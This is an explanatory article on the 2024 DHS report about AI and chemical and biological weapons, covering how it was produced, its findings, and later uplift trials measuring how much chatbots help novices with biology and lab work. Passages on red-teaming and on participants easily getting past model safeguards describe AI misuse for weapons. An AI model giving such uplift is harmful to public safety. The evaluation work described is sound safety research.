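# The 2024 Department of Homeland Security report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

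## The order, the office and the report

In April 2024 the United States Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave President Joe Biden a 24-page report on how artificial intelligence might help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Biden had asked for it in Executive Order 14110, the broad order on AI that he signed on October 30, 2023. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD), a DHS office that mostly supplied detectors and training, wrote the report, and the department published the full text in June 2024. The recommendations were not binding, but DHS expected them to shape later policy, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress broke up the office through a 2026 spending law, as Chemical Facility Security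 News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) reported.

This account of the report's contents is based on news coverage that quotes it and on interviews with officials, mainly Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary who led CWMD at the time.

Officials abbreviate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN. Chemical weapons poison people with toxic compounds such as nerve agents. Biological weapons spread a pathogen, or a toxin that a living thing produces. A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon gets its force from splitting or fusing atoms. The knowledge, skill, equipment and materials an attacker needs to use any of these weapons form a barrier to entry. The worry is that AI lowers this barrier. Specialists call the added ability "uplift" and measure it against what the same person could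 do with other available resources, such as a search engine or a university library. A chatbot that repeats a textbook may therefore give dangerous information but very little uplift.

Much of the science involved is dual-use, meaning it can be used for beneficial or harmful purposes. Axios' *DHS* (2024) gave an example from the report: publicly available AI models can help scientists design new molecules and understand how proteins and toxins interact in the body. That knowledge is useful for developing both antidotes and poisons.

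### The office

Congress created CWMD in December 2018 by merging the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office with most of the Office of Health Affairs. Under the law, codified in the U.S. Code as *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* (2024), the office develops DHS's strategy and policy for detecting unauthorized CBRN materials and protecting the country against attacks that use them. That mission covers all four classes, but the detailed duties that follow it are almost entirely about nuclear devices and radioactive material, a legacy of the older detection office.

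In a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), Callahan described the job as everything "left of boom", meaning prevention, detection and training before an attack. After an attack, the Federal Bureau of Investigation takes over, or the Department of Energy if the attack is radiological or nuclear. In her March 20 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Securing our Nation from WMDs*, Callahan (2024) listed air monitoring for biological agents in more than 30 metropolitan areas, over 36,000 personal radiation detectors bought since fiscal 2020, and mobile detection equipment that the office had sent out 180 times in a year. She asked for $418 million and 259 federal staff. CWMD already used AI for some tasks, including cargo screening and disease surveillance, but its mission did not include supervising the companies that build AI models.

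The 2018 law authorized CWMD for only five years, so the office was due to close on December 21, 2023, during the period Biden had allowed for the report. Congress kept it open, but Callahan told the subcommittee that 24 federal employees, about a tenth of the workforce, had left between October and February. She later told the Washington AI Network that the report demonstrated the office's "value proposition". Callahan is the best-placed public witness to what the report contains and why, but she was also arguing for her office's survival at the time.

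### The companies' promises of 2023

When Biden signed the order, the leading AI companies had already made promises about some of these weapons. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection agreed to voluntary commitments in July 2023, PBS reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) that Apple had joined in July 2024, the month after DHS published its report.

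The commitment most relevant to CBRN is red teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to get harmful output from it. In the July text, the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), the companies agreed to red-team major new models with their own staff and outside experts. They would give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways a system could lower barriers to entry for developing, acquiring or using weapons. That line does not mention nuclear weapons. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights by limiting access to employees whose jobs required it and running a program to detect insider threats. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Two further promises, to share information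 about dangerous capabilities and to reward outsiders who report flaws, also recur in some form in the DHS recommendations.

These promises were narrow. The July version applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compared each new model with the most advanced one its own developer had made. Both versions excluded models already in use and, in practice, would exclude most small specialist models trained on molecules or genes. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. In the July document, the White House called them a first step toward binding obligations.

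The text also did not explain what a competent chemical or biological test would involve. Callahan told the Washington AI Network that the commitments were "pretty broad" and "pretty generic", and that CWMD had used them as a "springboard". She compared them to a self-regulation scheme for online advertising that she had worked on with companies in the early 2000s. Everyone agreed to the rules, but each company applied them in its own way, without real enforcement, and in her view the result was a race to the bottom. She wanted the government to give AI developers common standards before the same thing happened with AI.

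### What the order required

Biden's instructions to DHS are in section 4.4(a)(i) of the order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The purpose was to understand and reduce the risk of people misusing AI to develop or use CBRN weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Biden gave the Secretary of Homeland Security, then Alejandro Mayorkas, 180 days to do the following:

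- evaluate the potential for people to misuse AI in developing or producing CBRN threats, in consultation with the Secretary of Energy and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, while also considering how AI could help counter those threats;
- ask specialists at AI companies, universities, the Energy Department and independent testing groups, where appropriate, what models can do and how to limit their misuse;
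- submit a report to the President on the progress of this work, with an assessment of the types of AI model that may present CBRN risks to the United States;
- include in that report recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use of these models", among them requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails.

The word "types" in section 4.4(a)(i) left DHS free to look at AI models of any size or purpose. These included large language models, which learn from text and answer in text; biological design tools, which learn from biological data and propose proteins, genomes or other molecules; and retrosynthesis tools, which work backward from a target chemical to possible ways of making it. Elsewhere in the order, Biden defined a narrower category, the "dual-use foundation model". This was roughly a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions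 of parameters that performed, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks posing a serious security risk. The first example was a model that substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model could meet this definition even if its developer had added safeguards. A model trained only on protein sequences would usually fall outside it, because such a model is not general-purpose and may be far smaller.

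Biden also asked for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing" AI models, from training through release to customers' use, and he asked for "requirements". The "or" allowed DHS to recommend guidance and voluntary standards, though the request reads like an invitation to propose rules. Callahan chose guidance and voluntary standards. She told Nover, in *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, that her office was not asking for new authorities or regulations "in the first instance", though it might revisit the question if it found gaps.

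The order included several other measures against the same danger. It told the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, set a reporting threshold for large models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and started work on screening purchases of synthetic DNA.

### Submission and publication

The work was well advanced by March, when Callahan testified to the subcommittee that AI would likely lower the barrier for actors at every level of sophistication to "conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". The phrase "conceptualize and conduct" later appeared in the report.

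The 180 days from October 30 ended on Saturday, April 27, 2024. On Monday, April 29, DHS (2024) announced that it had submitted the report. The same day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) listed every 180-day task in the order as completed on schedule. The public received a fact sheet. The DHS news release invited people to "read the DHS report" but directed them to the fact sheet by title, and Barr's (2024) ABC News article, *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, referred to "selected excerpts". Articles about the report from that spring therefore mostly describe a summary. They may also confuse the report with DHS's AI guidelines for critical infrastructure, which DHS issued on the same day and in the same release.

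In an interview the following month, Callahan told FedScoop's *DHS official* that the President's advisers had recommended making the report public. DHS did so in late June, but accounts differ on the day. MeriTalk gave Friday, June 21. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), dated Monday, June 24, said the report was "made public Monday" and claimed to have seen it first. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* also attributed the news to a DHS statement on Monday. The simplest explanation is that DHS put the document online on Friday and publicized it on Monday, but none of these outlets confirms that. Some trackers use neither date. Digital Policy Alert, for example, lists the report under April 29, the day of the fact sheet.

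### Why chemistry and biology

The report deals mainly with chemical and biological threats, although its title also covers radiological and nuclear ones. The White House's April summary likewise described it as a report on "chemical and biological threats."

Callahan gave the same explanation in several interviews. She told Nover that AI was further along in chemistry and biology and that some models had already taken in chemical and biological formulas. She told FedScoop that much chemical and biological information is on the open internet, where AI developers can collect it for training, while radiological and nuclear research is often on closed networks or classified systems. The Department of Energy, which runs the government's nuclear weapons work, was writing a separate classified report, so CWMD left the radiological and nuclear questions to that department. A department spokesperson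 told FedScoop that its report on nuclear threats was still in progress.

This is an argument about timing. When Nover asked whether the choice reflected how soon the country would face each threat rather than how severe it was, Callahan replied that any attack with weapons of mass destruction was "low probability, but high impact", and that AI for chemistry and biology was more mature. Javed Ali, a former senior counterterrorism official at the National Security Council, took a similar view, telling Barr that AI would probably help more with research and theoretical design than with making and deploying weapons, especially nuclear ones.

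The reasoning is convincing for nuclear weapons, because an attacker would need both secret designs and scarce fissile material. It is weaker for radiological weapons. A dirty bomb depends more on obtaining radioactive material than on classified science, so closed networks offer less protection, and the companies had included radiological risks on their own red-teaming list in 2023. Section 4.4(a)(i) of Biden's order also assigned all four classes to DHS, in consultation with the Secretary of Energy, rather than dividing them between the two departments. Because the Energy Department's report was classified, the public received no comparable assessment of radiological and nuclear threats. The published DHS report refers to "CBRN attacks", but its analysis is mostly about chemicals and pathogens.

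## How the assessment was made and what evidence it used

CWMD built the report mainly by talking to people. Callahan told the Washington AI Network that her staff had spoken with every major developer of large language models, as well as trade associations, think tanks, academics and foreign allies. FedScoop also listed the Department of Energy and outside model evaluators. According to MeriTalk, Mayorkas credited much the same groups in the report itself. Georgia Tech's account of a visit Callahan made that September also mentioned the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Biden's order had named most of these groups, but CWMD seems to have added the think tanks, trade associations and allies itself.

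Callahan did not name the companies or countries in these interviews, or say how many people her staff spoke to. She did not list the makers of biological design tools as a separate group. Many of those tools come from university laboratories, so the conversations with academics may have covered them. Still, the consultation looks most thorough on language models.

CWMD then discussed its findings with other federal agencies, "pretty extensively and repeatedly" in Callahan's words, to check that it had "the right lens". The AI Safety Institute, a new testing body in the Commerce Department, took part, although it had only just hired specialists in chemical and biological threats. This kind of review is useful for a subject that involves so many agencies' legal powers, from export controls to privacy, because officials can correct mistakes about their own programs and object to proposals they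 could not carry out. But agreement among agencies does not add evidence about what AI models can do, and repeated rounds of comment tend to favor wording that everyone can accept.

### Uneven testing among developers

Through the consultation, DHS found that developers already had internal evaluations and red teaming, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the report, but did this work in different ways. Callahan told the Washington AI Network that some had hired chemists and biologists, some used their ordinary safety and security staff, and some asked DHS to look at what they were building. In the report, DHS described "inconsistent access to relevant CBRN expertise", as Axios quoted it, and gave this as a reason for industry, government and academia to keep talking. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reported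 that DHS thought the uneven expertise and varied methods added to the risk.

If a chatbot gives a tester instructions for making a toxic compound, a chemist can judge whether the steps would work and whether they include the details beginners usually get wrong. A general safety team can see that the subject is alarming but may not know whether the answer is correct. It could block harmless chemistry and miss a dangerous answer written in ordinary laboratory language. Two companies could then both report that their models had passed a chemical weapons test, even though passing meant something different at each company.

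Hiring scientists solves only part of this problem, because a good chemist may know little about weapons. FedScoop reported that DHS proposed training model evaluators who passed background checks or held security clearances on specific high-risk materials and ways of spreading them. That proposal makes sense only if the government holds some of the relevant knowledge. Evaluators who understand only AI or only biology can also make serious mistakes about the other field. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* criticizes studies of AI and biosecurity for varying widely and for sometimes lacking real experts in either computer science or biology.

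The finding that companies test their AI models differently is probably the best supported in the report. Asking the companies about their methods is a good way to discover such differences, and they had little reason to invent a problem that reflected badly on them. This finding also weakens the report's other findings about AI models. If the developers' tests were not comparable, CWMD could not combine the results into a reliable picture of what the models could do.

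### Whether DHS tested any models

In her interviews with FedScoop, Nover and the Washington AI Network, Callahan did not mention any test that DHS ran or commissioned. The department's April 29 news release and the press coverage of the published text do not mention one either. DHS said only that it had worked with CWMD to "analyze the risk" and that the report came from "extensive collaboration".

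Tests may still have taken place. Officials would probably classify a test that drew useful weapons information out of a model, and Callahan told Nover that she did not want to "give away too many secrets" about the threats. She also did not say how DHS responded to the developers who asked it to look at their work.

Still, the timetable makes a large testing program unlikely. In his executive order (Federal Register, 2023), Biden gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to plan and, as far as law and funding allowed, build tools to evaluate chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards, had the same 270 days to write guidelines for red teaming. Both deadlines fell in late July 2024, three months after the DHS report was due, so CWMD had to describe the risk before the government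 had agreed on how to measure it.

The report's advice and the limited role DHS was later given in classified testing also suggest that the department had not run a serious classified testing program itself. Callahan said DHS recommended that the government give private developers benchmarks and guidelines for red-teaming their own models, rather than red-team the models itself. Six months after DHS submitted the report, the White House (2024) issued a national security memorandum directing the Energy Department, DHS and the AI Safety Institute to draw up a roadmap for "future classified evaluations" of chemical and biological risks. DHS's ongoing role was to advise on whether proposed tests were feasible and to help interpret the results, while the Energy Department would provide the facilities.

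CWMD may also have had access to test results that companies reported to the government. Biden told the Commerce Department to require, within 90 days, that developers of the largest models report any red teaming they had done on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. Some of those results could therefore have reached the government before CWMD finished. Callahan did not say in these interviews whether her office saw any.

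### What expert judgment can show

Consultation is a reasonable way to find plausible routes to harm. A chemist knows which steps in a synthesis usually fail, and a developer knows what help its model gives with such problems. Together they can work out where a model might matter. Callahan described to Nover an approach she called "pathway defeat", which means placing obstacles at several stages between an attacker's first idea and a finished weapon. Officials need a good understanding of those stages to do that, and experts can provide it without running tests. Experts can also identify gaps in practice and in law.

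Consulting experts cannot establish how much a model helps people. Measuring that uplift requires observing how people perform with the model and comparing them with similar people who work without it. An expert who finds a chatbot's answer accurate does not know whether a beginner could follow it in a laboratory. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* lists methods that go further than consultation, including automated questions, red teaming and randomized trials. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes human uplift studies as the most direct way to measure the risk and treats automated benchmarks as a proxy.

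The report's wording mostly stays within this limit. In the passages Nextgov quoted, DHS described possibilities, which experts can judge. It wrote that AI tools "may lead to significant changes" in the threats to national security and "could increase the likelihood" of dangerous research outcomes.

Callahan was firmer in her interviews. She told Nover that AI "is going to" lower barriers to entry, which is a forecast, and she told the Washington AI Network that AI had not yet made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat. The second statement amounts to an estimate of zero uplift, but CWMD's interviews could establish at most that the people it asked knew of no clear case.

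She also told FedScoop that "they say" ChatGPT is like having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, and that later models might be more like a graduate student. This comparison is hard to use in a risk assessment because an undergraduate's help might be valuable to someone who has never studied biology but worthless to a professional virologist. It also doesn't address whether the student's advice is correct.

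In 2008 a commission created by Congress predicted that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction would more likely than not occur by the end of 2013. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* notes that the commission arguably did not substantiate this prediction in its own report, and that this may have encouraged people who thought the biological threat exaggerated. Press accounts of the DHS report quote no similar probability, and leaving one out was the right decision given the evidence CWMD had.

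The choice of people and questions also matters. Gladstone AI, a four-person firm working for the State Department, interviewed more than 200 people in and around the AI industry for a report published in March 2024. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* called the result "pretty dire". Callahan, whose report reached the President the following month, told the Washington AI Network that she was less worried after working on it and that she wanted it to be "clear eyed and not alarmist". Both reports relied heavily on conversations with knowledgeable people, but Gladstone's team came away much more frightened. Gladstone had also asked a broader question, about the dangers of AI in general.

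### The developers as witnesses

The AI companies told CWMD about the risks of their products, and CWMD then made recommendations about the companies. The companies may also have helped shape those recommendations, since CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI's Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024) described the report as drawing on "contributions and recommendations" from private AI laboratories, among others.

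A company that expects new rules has a reason to understate what its models can do, but it may also have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Axios pointed out that large technology companies stand to profit from closed models, and that national security officials often cite the risk of weapons when they argue against open ones. So readers cannot correct for the companies' interests simply by assuming that the risk is higher than the companies admitted.

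The AI developers had close relations with the department. Barr reported that a week before DHS submitted the report, it announced an AI safety board whose members included the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Alphabet. According to MeriTalk, the report recommended that this board help spread information and best practices. Callahan described the developers as "very supportive" and anxious to do the right thing. As a result, the companies could accept the recommendations fairly easily. These relied on guidance and voluntary standards and did not include government red teaming of the companies' models.

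None of this shows that the companies steered the outcome. Mayorkas already thought that regulation reacts too slowly to new threats, so the preference for guidance may have been his. Some developers had invited DHS to examine their work, so the advice against government red teaming is hard to explain as a simple favor to industry. A report written to please the companies would probably not have mentioned that their expertise was uneven.

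There is also a strong case for relying on the developers. They had the test results and the models, including unreleased versions. Most outsiders could try only the public version of a closed model, with its safeguards switched on. CWMD had 180 days and a staff hired mainly for other work. If it had not consulted the companies, it would have had to guess at facts they could have told it.

The weakness was that there was no visible check on what the companies said. CWMD did consult outside evaluators, but Callahan did not say whether any of them had tested the same models and confirmed the companies' accounts. NIST later improved the government's position by making agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, although the agreements did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced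 Artificial Intelligence*. Access still depends on the companies' consent. President Trump's June 2026 order on testing new models also relies on their voluntary cooperation, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

### What Biden asked for and what DHS delivered

Biden told DHS to consult experts "to evaluate AI model capabilities". Read strictly, this required an evaluation carried out with experts' help, but a looser reading would let DHS simply collect their opinions. CWMD seems to have taken the looser reading, which had some support in the order because Biden asked for a report on the "progress" of the work and did not insist on finished results. MeriTalk reported that Mayorkas wrote in the report that it was meant to provide "longer-term objectives", which describes setting an agenda more than measuring what models can do.

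The report contained six findings, each with several recommendations, according to Clements (2024) in *The New CBRN Paradigm*. It considered AI's benefits, as requested, and Clements quotes a finding that using AI to prevent, detect and respond to CBRN threats "could yield important or emergent benefits".

DHS considered several types of AI model besides chatbots. Nextgov's account of the report mentions large language models, biological design tools and foundation models built for biology or chemistry, and MeriTalk's adds chemical retrosynthesis tools. Neither outlet describes a ranking of these types by danger, or a test to distinguish risky models from harmless ones of the same type. CWMD would have needed comparable results to produce either, and it had found that the developers' methods were inconsistent.

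Open models received little attention. Callahan told Nover that the subject came up but "wasn't the focus of the report", and that she cared more about the data inside a model than about whether it was open. This is a gap in an assessment of model types, because someone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, a danger Biden raised elsewhere in the order. Open models probably got little attention because he had assigned the question of widely available weights to the Commerce Department, with a deadline three months after CWMD's.

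DHS proposed that the government evaluate the safety of language models by writing standard questions for them and setting thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop found it unclear what that would involve. CWMD had collected opinions about where the dangers were, but choosing a threshold would require test results that the government did not yet have in any consistent form.

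## What the report found about language models

In its main finding about language models, DHS wrote that publicly available AI tools could lower the barrier to entry for malicious people who want information on the composition, development and delivery of chemical and biological weapons, according to Nextgov. Much of that information is already public, but it is spread over many papers and databases, and someone without training may not know which facts matter or how they fit together. A chatbot could therefore help such a person without revealing any secrets. Callahan told FedScoop that she was worried about new information, but also about "newly visible information that was distilled as a mosaic" by generative AI.

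Someone who knows how to make a weapon still has to build it. DHS noted that access to a laboratory remained a hurdle, but warned that automated laboratories that take orders remotely could make access easier. Callahan told Nover, "The physical creation of these threats remains hard."

DHS also wrote that "known limitations" in American biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement, combined with more use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether or not anyone intended them. A gap in the rules does little harm while few people know enough to exploit it, but it becomes more dangerous if AI gives more people that knowledge. Accidents may also become more likely, since a well-meaning amateur with a chatbot may attempt an experiment they can't do safely.

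This reasoning is plausible, but it could be wrong if the information was already easy enough to get without AI, or if the people who lacked it could not have done the laboratory work even with it. Settling either point requires measurement.

### The report and the headlines

Some news coverage made the report's claims sound more certain than they were. DHS wrote that widespread access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland from malign actors' enhanced ability" to plan and carry out CBRN attacks. Bloomberg Government quoted that sentence, but opened the same story with the claim that AI "can make it easier for adversaries to deploy catastrophic weapons". In April, when only excerpts were public, Barr had gone further, writing that AI "will make it easier" for bad actors to carry out attacks of all four kinds, under a headline that described the change in the present tense.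 Barr also wrote of a "lack of regulations", where DHS had written of "known limitations" of existing rules. Nextgov's headline, *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024), was closer to DHS's wording.

DHS was partly to blame for this, because its sentence applied the word "may" to the risks but made the attackers' "enhanced ability" read like an established fact.

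On July 1, Callahan told the Washington AI Network that AI "has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier". This contradicts Barr's headline but is consistent with the report, since AI could still make it easier later. Anyone who read the April coverage and then heard the July interview could reasonably have concluded that DHS had changed its mind, but DHS had never published the headline's stronger claim.

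"Not yet" is also the easiest of these statements to test, since it describes a specific effect at a specific time, but "creating" could mean either designing something on a computer or producing it in a laboratory. Callahan probably meant producing it in a laboratory, since she had told FedScoop that an AI model's help was "mostly on the computer" and that the model was "not yet able to do it in real life".

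### Stopping an attacker between idea and execution

Callahan's "pathway defeat", her idea of placing obstacles along an attacker's path, builds on this gap between digital work and laboratory work. An attacker has to turn an idea into a plan, solve the technical problems, get materials, make the weapon work and then use it. Callahan told Nover that she wanted to build "off-ramps" from this path into the guidance for AI developers. The earliest would stop a person from getting a new formula from an AI model, and later ones would catch the person while the threat was in development. She was especially concerned about the border between digital and physical work. She told FedScoop that a breach of that border was a "three-to-five-year risk", which would put it between 2027 and 2029.

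A hypothetical example shows why it matters which stage AI helps with. Suppose a beginner has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, a 20% chance of then solving the design problems on a computer, and a 5% chance of then succeeding in the laboratory. If these chances are independent, the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If an AI model raises the chance of solving the design problems to 60% but doesn't help with laboratory work, the overall chance rises to 1.5%. The laboratory stage keeps the danger low, as Callahan said, but the danger has still tripled. A trained biologist who could already solve the design problems 95% of the time would gain almost nothing from the same model.

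The main problem in interpreting the research is that uplift depends on where a particular person would otherwise have failed, and a study of one stage can't measure the whole process.

### The studies of January 2024

Researchers had tried to measure uplift before DHS finished its report. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), of the research organization RAND, reported an exercise in which teams played the attackers. According to Walsh's (2024) critique in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, they recruited 15 teams of three people and asked each team to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Every team could use the internet. In each scenario, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot.

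Experts then scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility. According to the online summary *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, the average score of plans made with a chatbot did not differ significantly from that of the others, and the experts considered none of the plans viable. The summary lists 12 teams in the original group and three extra teams with different backgrounds.

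RAND concluded that the existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, but the researchers could have detected only a very large effect. Twelve teams divided among four scenarios and three conditions leave about four teams per condition. And if nearly every plan is bad, a chatbot may improve some of them without making any of them good. Walsh objected that RAND had announced a stronger conclusion, that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state actor, although the teams had only written plans and had not tried to carry them out.

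OpenAI ran a larger trial with 100 participants. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation*, 50 were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet with GPT-4, and set tasks covering the whole process from the first idea to release. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and added that the effect was not large enough to be conclusive. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it reported a possible effect that it could have dismissed as noise.

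Both results were public about three months before DHS submitted its report. Callahan's "not yet" summarized them fairly, but "not yet shown" would have been more accurate because neither study could rule out a modest benefit.

### Tests and trials on a computer

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on biology tests. The evaluation group METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems and, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question requires picking every correct statement from a list of four to ten, which is why even experts score only about 22%.

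Neither a high score nor an expert's good opinion of a chatbot's answer shows what a beginner could do with the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this directly by giving difficult problems to biology novices. Some had only the internet, while others also had several language models. The problems came from eight sets of tests, and participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest.

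Novices with AI did far better than novices without it, with average accuracy of just over 17% compared with about 5%. The headline figure, 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, so it somewhat exaggerates the increase, which was a little more than threefold. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%, respectively. Experts scored higher than novices with AI on a molecular biology test, with 32.5% against 25.3%.

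The exception was a long virology problem on which novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Everyone given that problem had received the key scientific paper beforehand. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this had removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped most. If they are right, the result supports DHS's view that language models mainly help people find and use information.

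The comparison with experts needs some caution. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten people, all from outside science and engineering, took the written tests, although each answered many questions. Some participants in the wider study had experience in evaluating language models, so these biology novices may not have been new to using AI. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them. This means the participants didn't use all the help available, and people who learn to use AI better could gain more.

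### The developers' response

Anthropic has run trials of this kind on its own models. Zhang and colleagues report that novices using Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to the company's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter category in its safety policy. Anthropic released that model in May 2025, less than a year after Callahan's interview. The evidence was weak by the usual standards of science, because many of these early uplift trials had only about 8 to 10 participants. But results from a large trial of each model would arrive long after the model's release, so acting on weak evidence was defensible.

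In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and the researchers concluded that current protections hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong for models in Anthropic's stricter category, such as Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study and which only 11% of participants used. The figure mostly describes older or less protected models. The participants were also answering test questions, and a question about troubleshooting an experiment looks much more innocent than a request for a weapon.

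### Trials in the laboratory

Written tests can't show whether someone could do the physical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt to test this at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were given a harmless three-day exercise with bacteria. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished.

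The numbers are too small to mean much, and staff advised anyone who got stuck. The researchers' observations are more useful. While preparing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could use images and sound, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The later model mostly avoided this, but participants complained that reading its long answers slowed the work.

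The best evidence comes from a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the automatic safety filters switched off. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

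Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This preregistered main outcome shows no benefit from AI but doesn't rule one out, because the confidence interval runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to an increase of 2.6 times. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. They calculated afterward that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

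The partial results, however, favored the AI group. People with AI succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. This difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but the researchers made several such comparisons, and one could easily be significant by chance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results in a statistical model built after the fact. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the organization that ran the trial,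 described this as a positive trend.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

#### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily learn from text. If this is the main obstacle, better language models won't remove it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records and found a less reassuring explanation. It looked at one task, which began with a choice of materials that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as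 choosing correctly, but many of them had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

This raises the success rate for the physical part of the task from 21% to as much as 41%. The higher figure is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, much of the failure happened before the task required manual skill, and the models had often given the wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work for RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They predict that newer models would help novices more, but they did not repeat the trial to test this.

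### Whether "not yet" still holds

The answer depends on the stage of the work. The table gives a judgment for beginners in biology.

| Stage | Public evidence | Does "not yet" hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and understanding information | Zhang and colleagues measured large gains on written tests | No |
| Planning an attack | Mouton and colleagues found no difference in 2024, but Anthropic later saw uplift in its own trials | Probably not |
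| Design work on a computer | On one DNA design task, novices with AI scored 77.8% and those without it 16.7%, in the trial by Zhang and colleagues | No |
| Laboratory work | Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in finished work, but more progress along the way | Possibly, for models from mid-2025 |
| Production in quantity and delivery | None of these studies tested it | Unknown |

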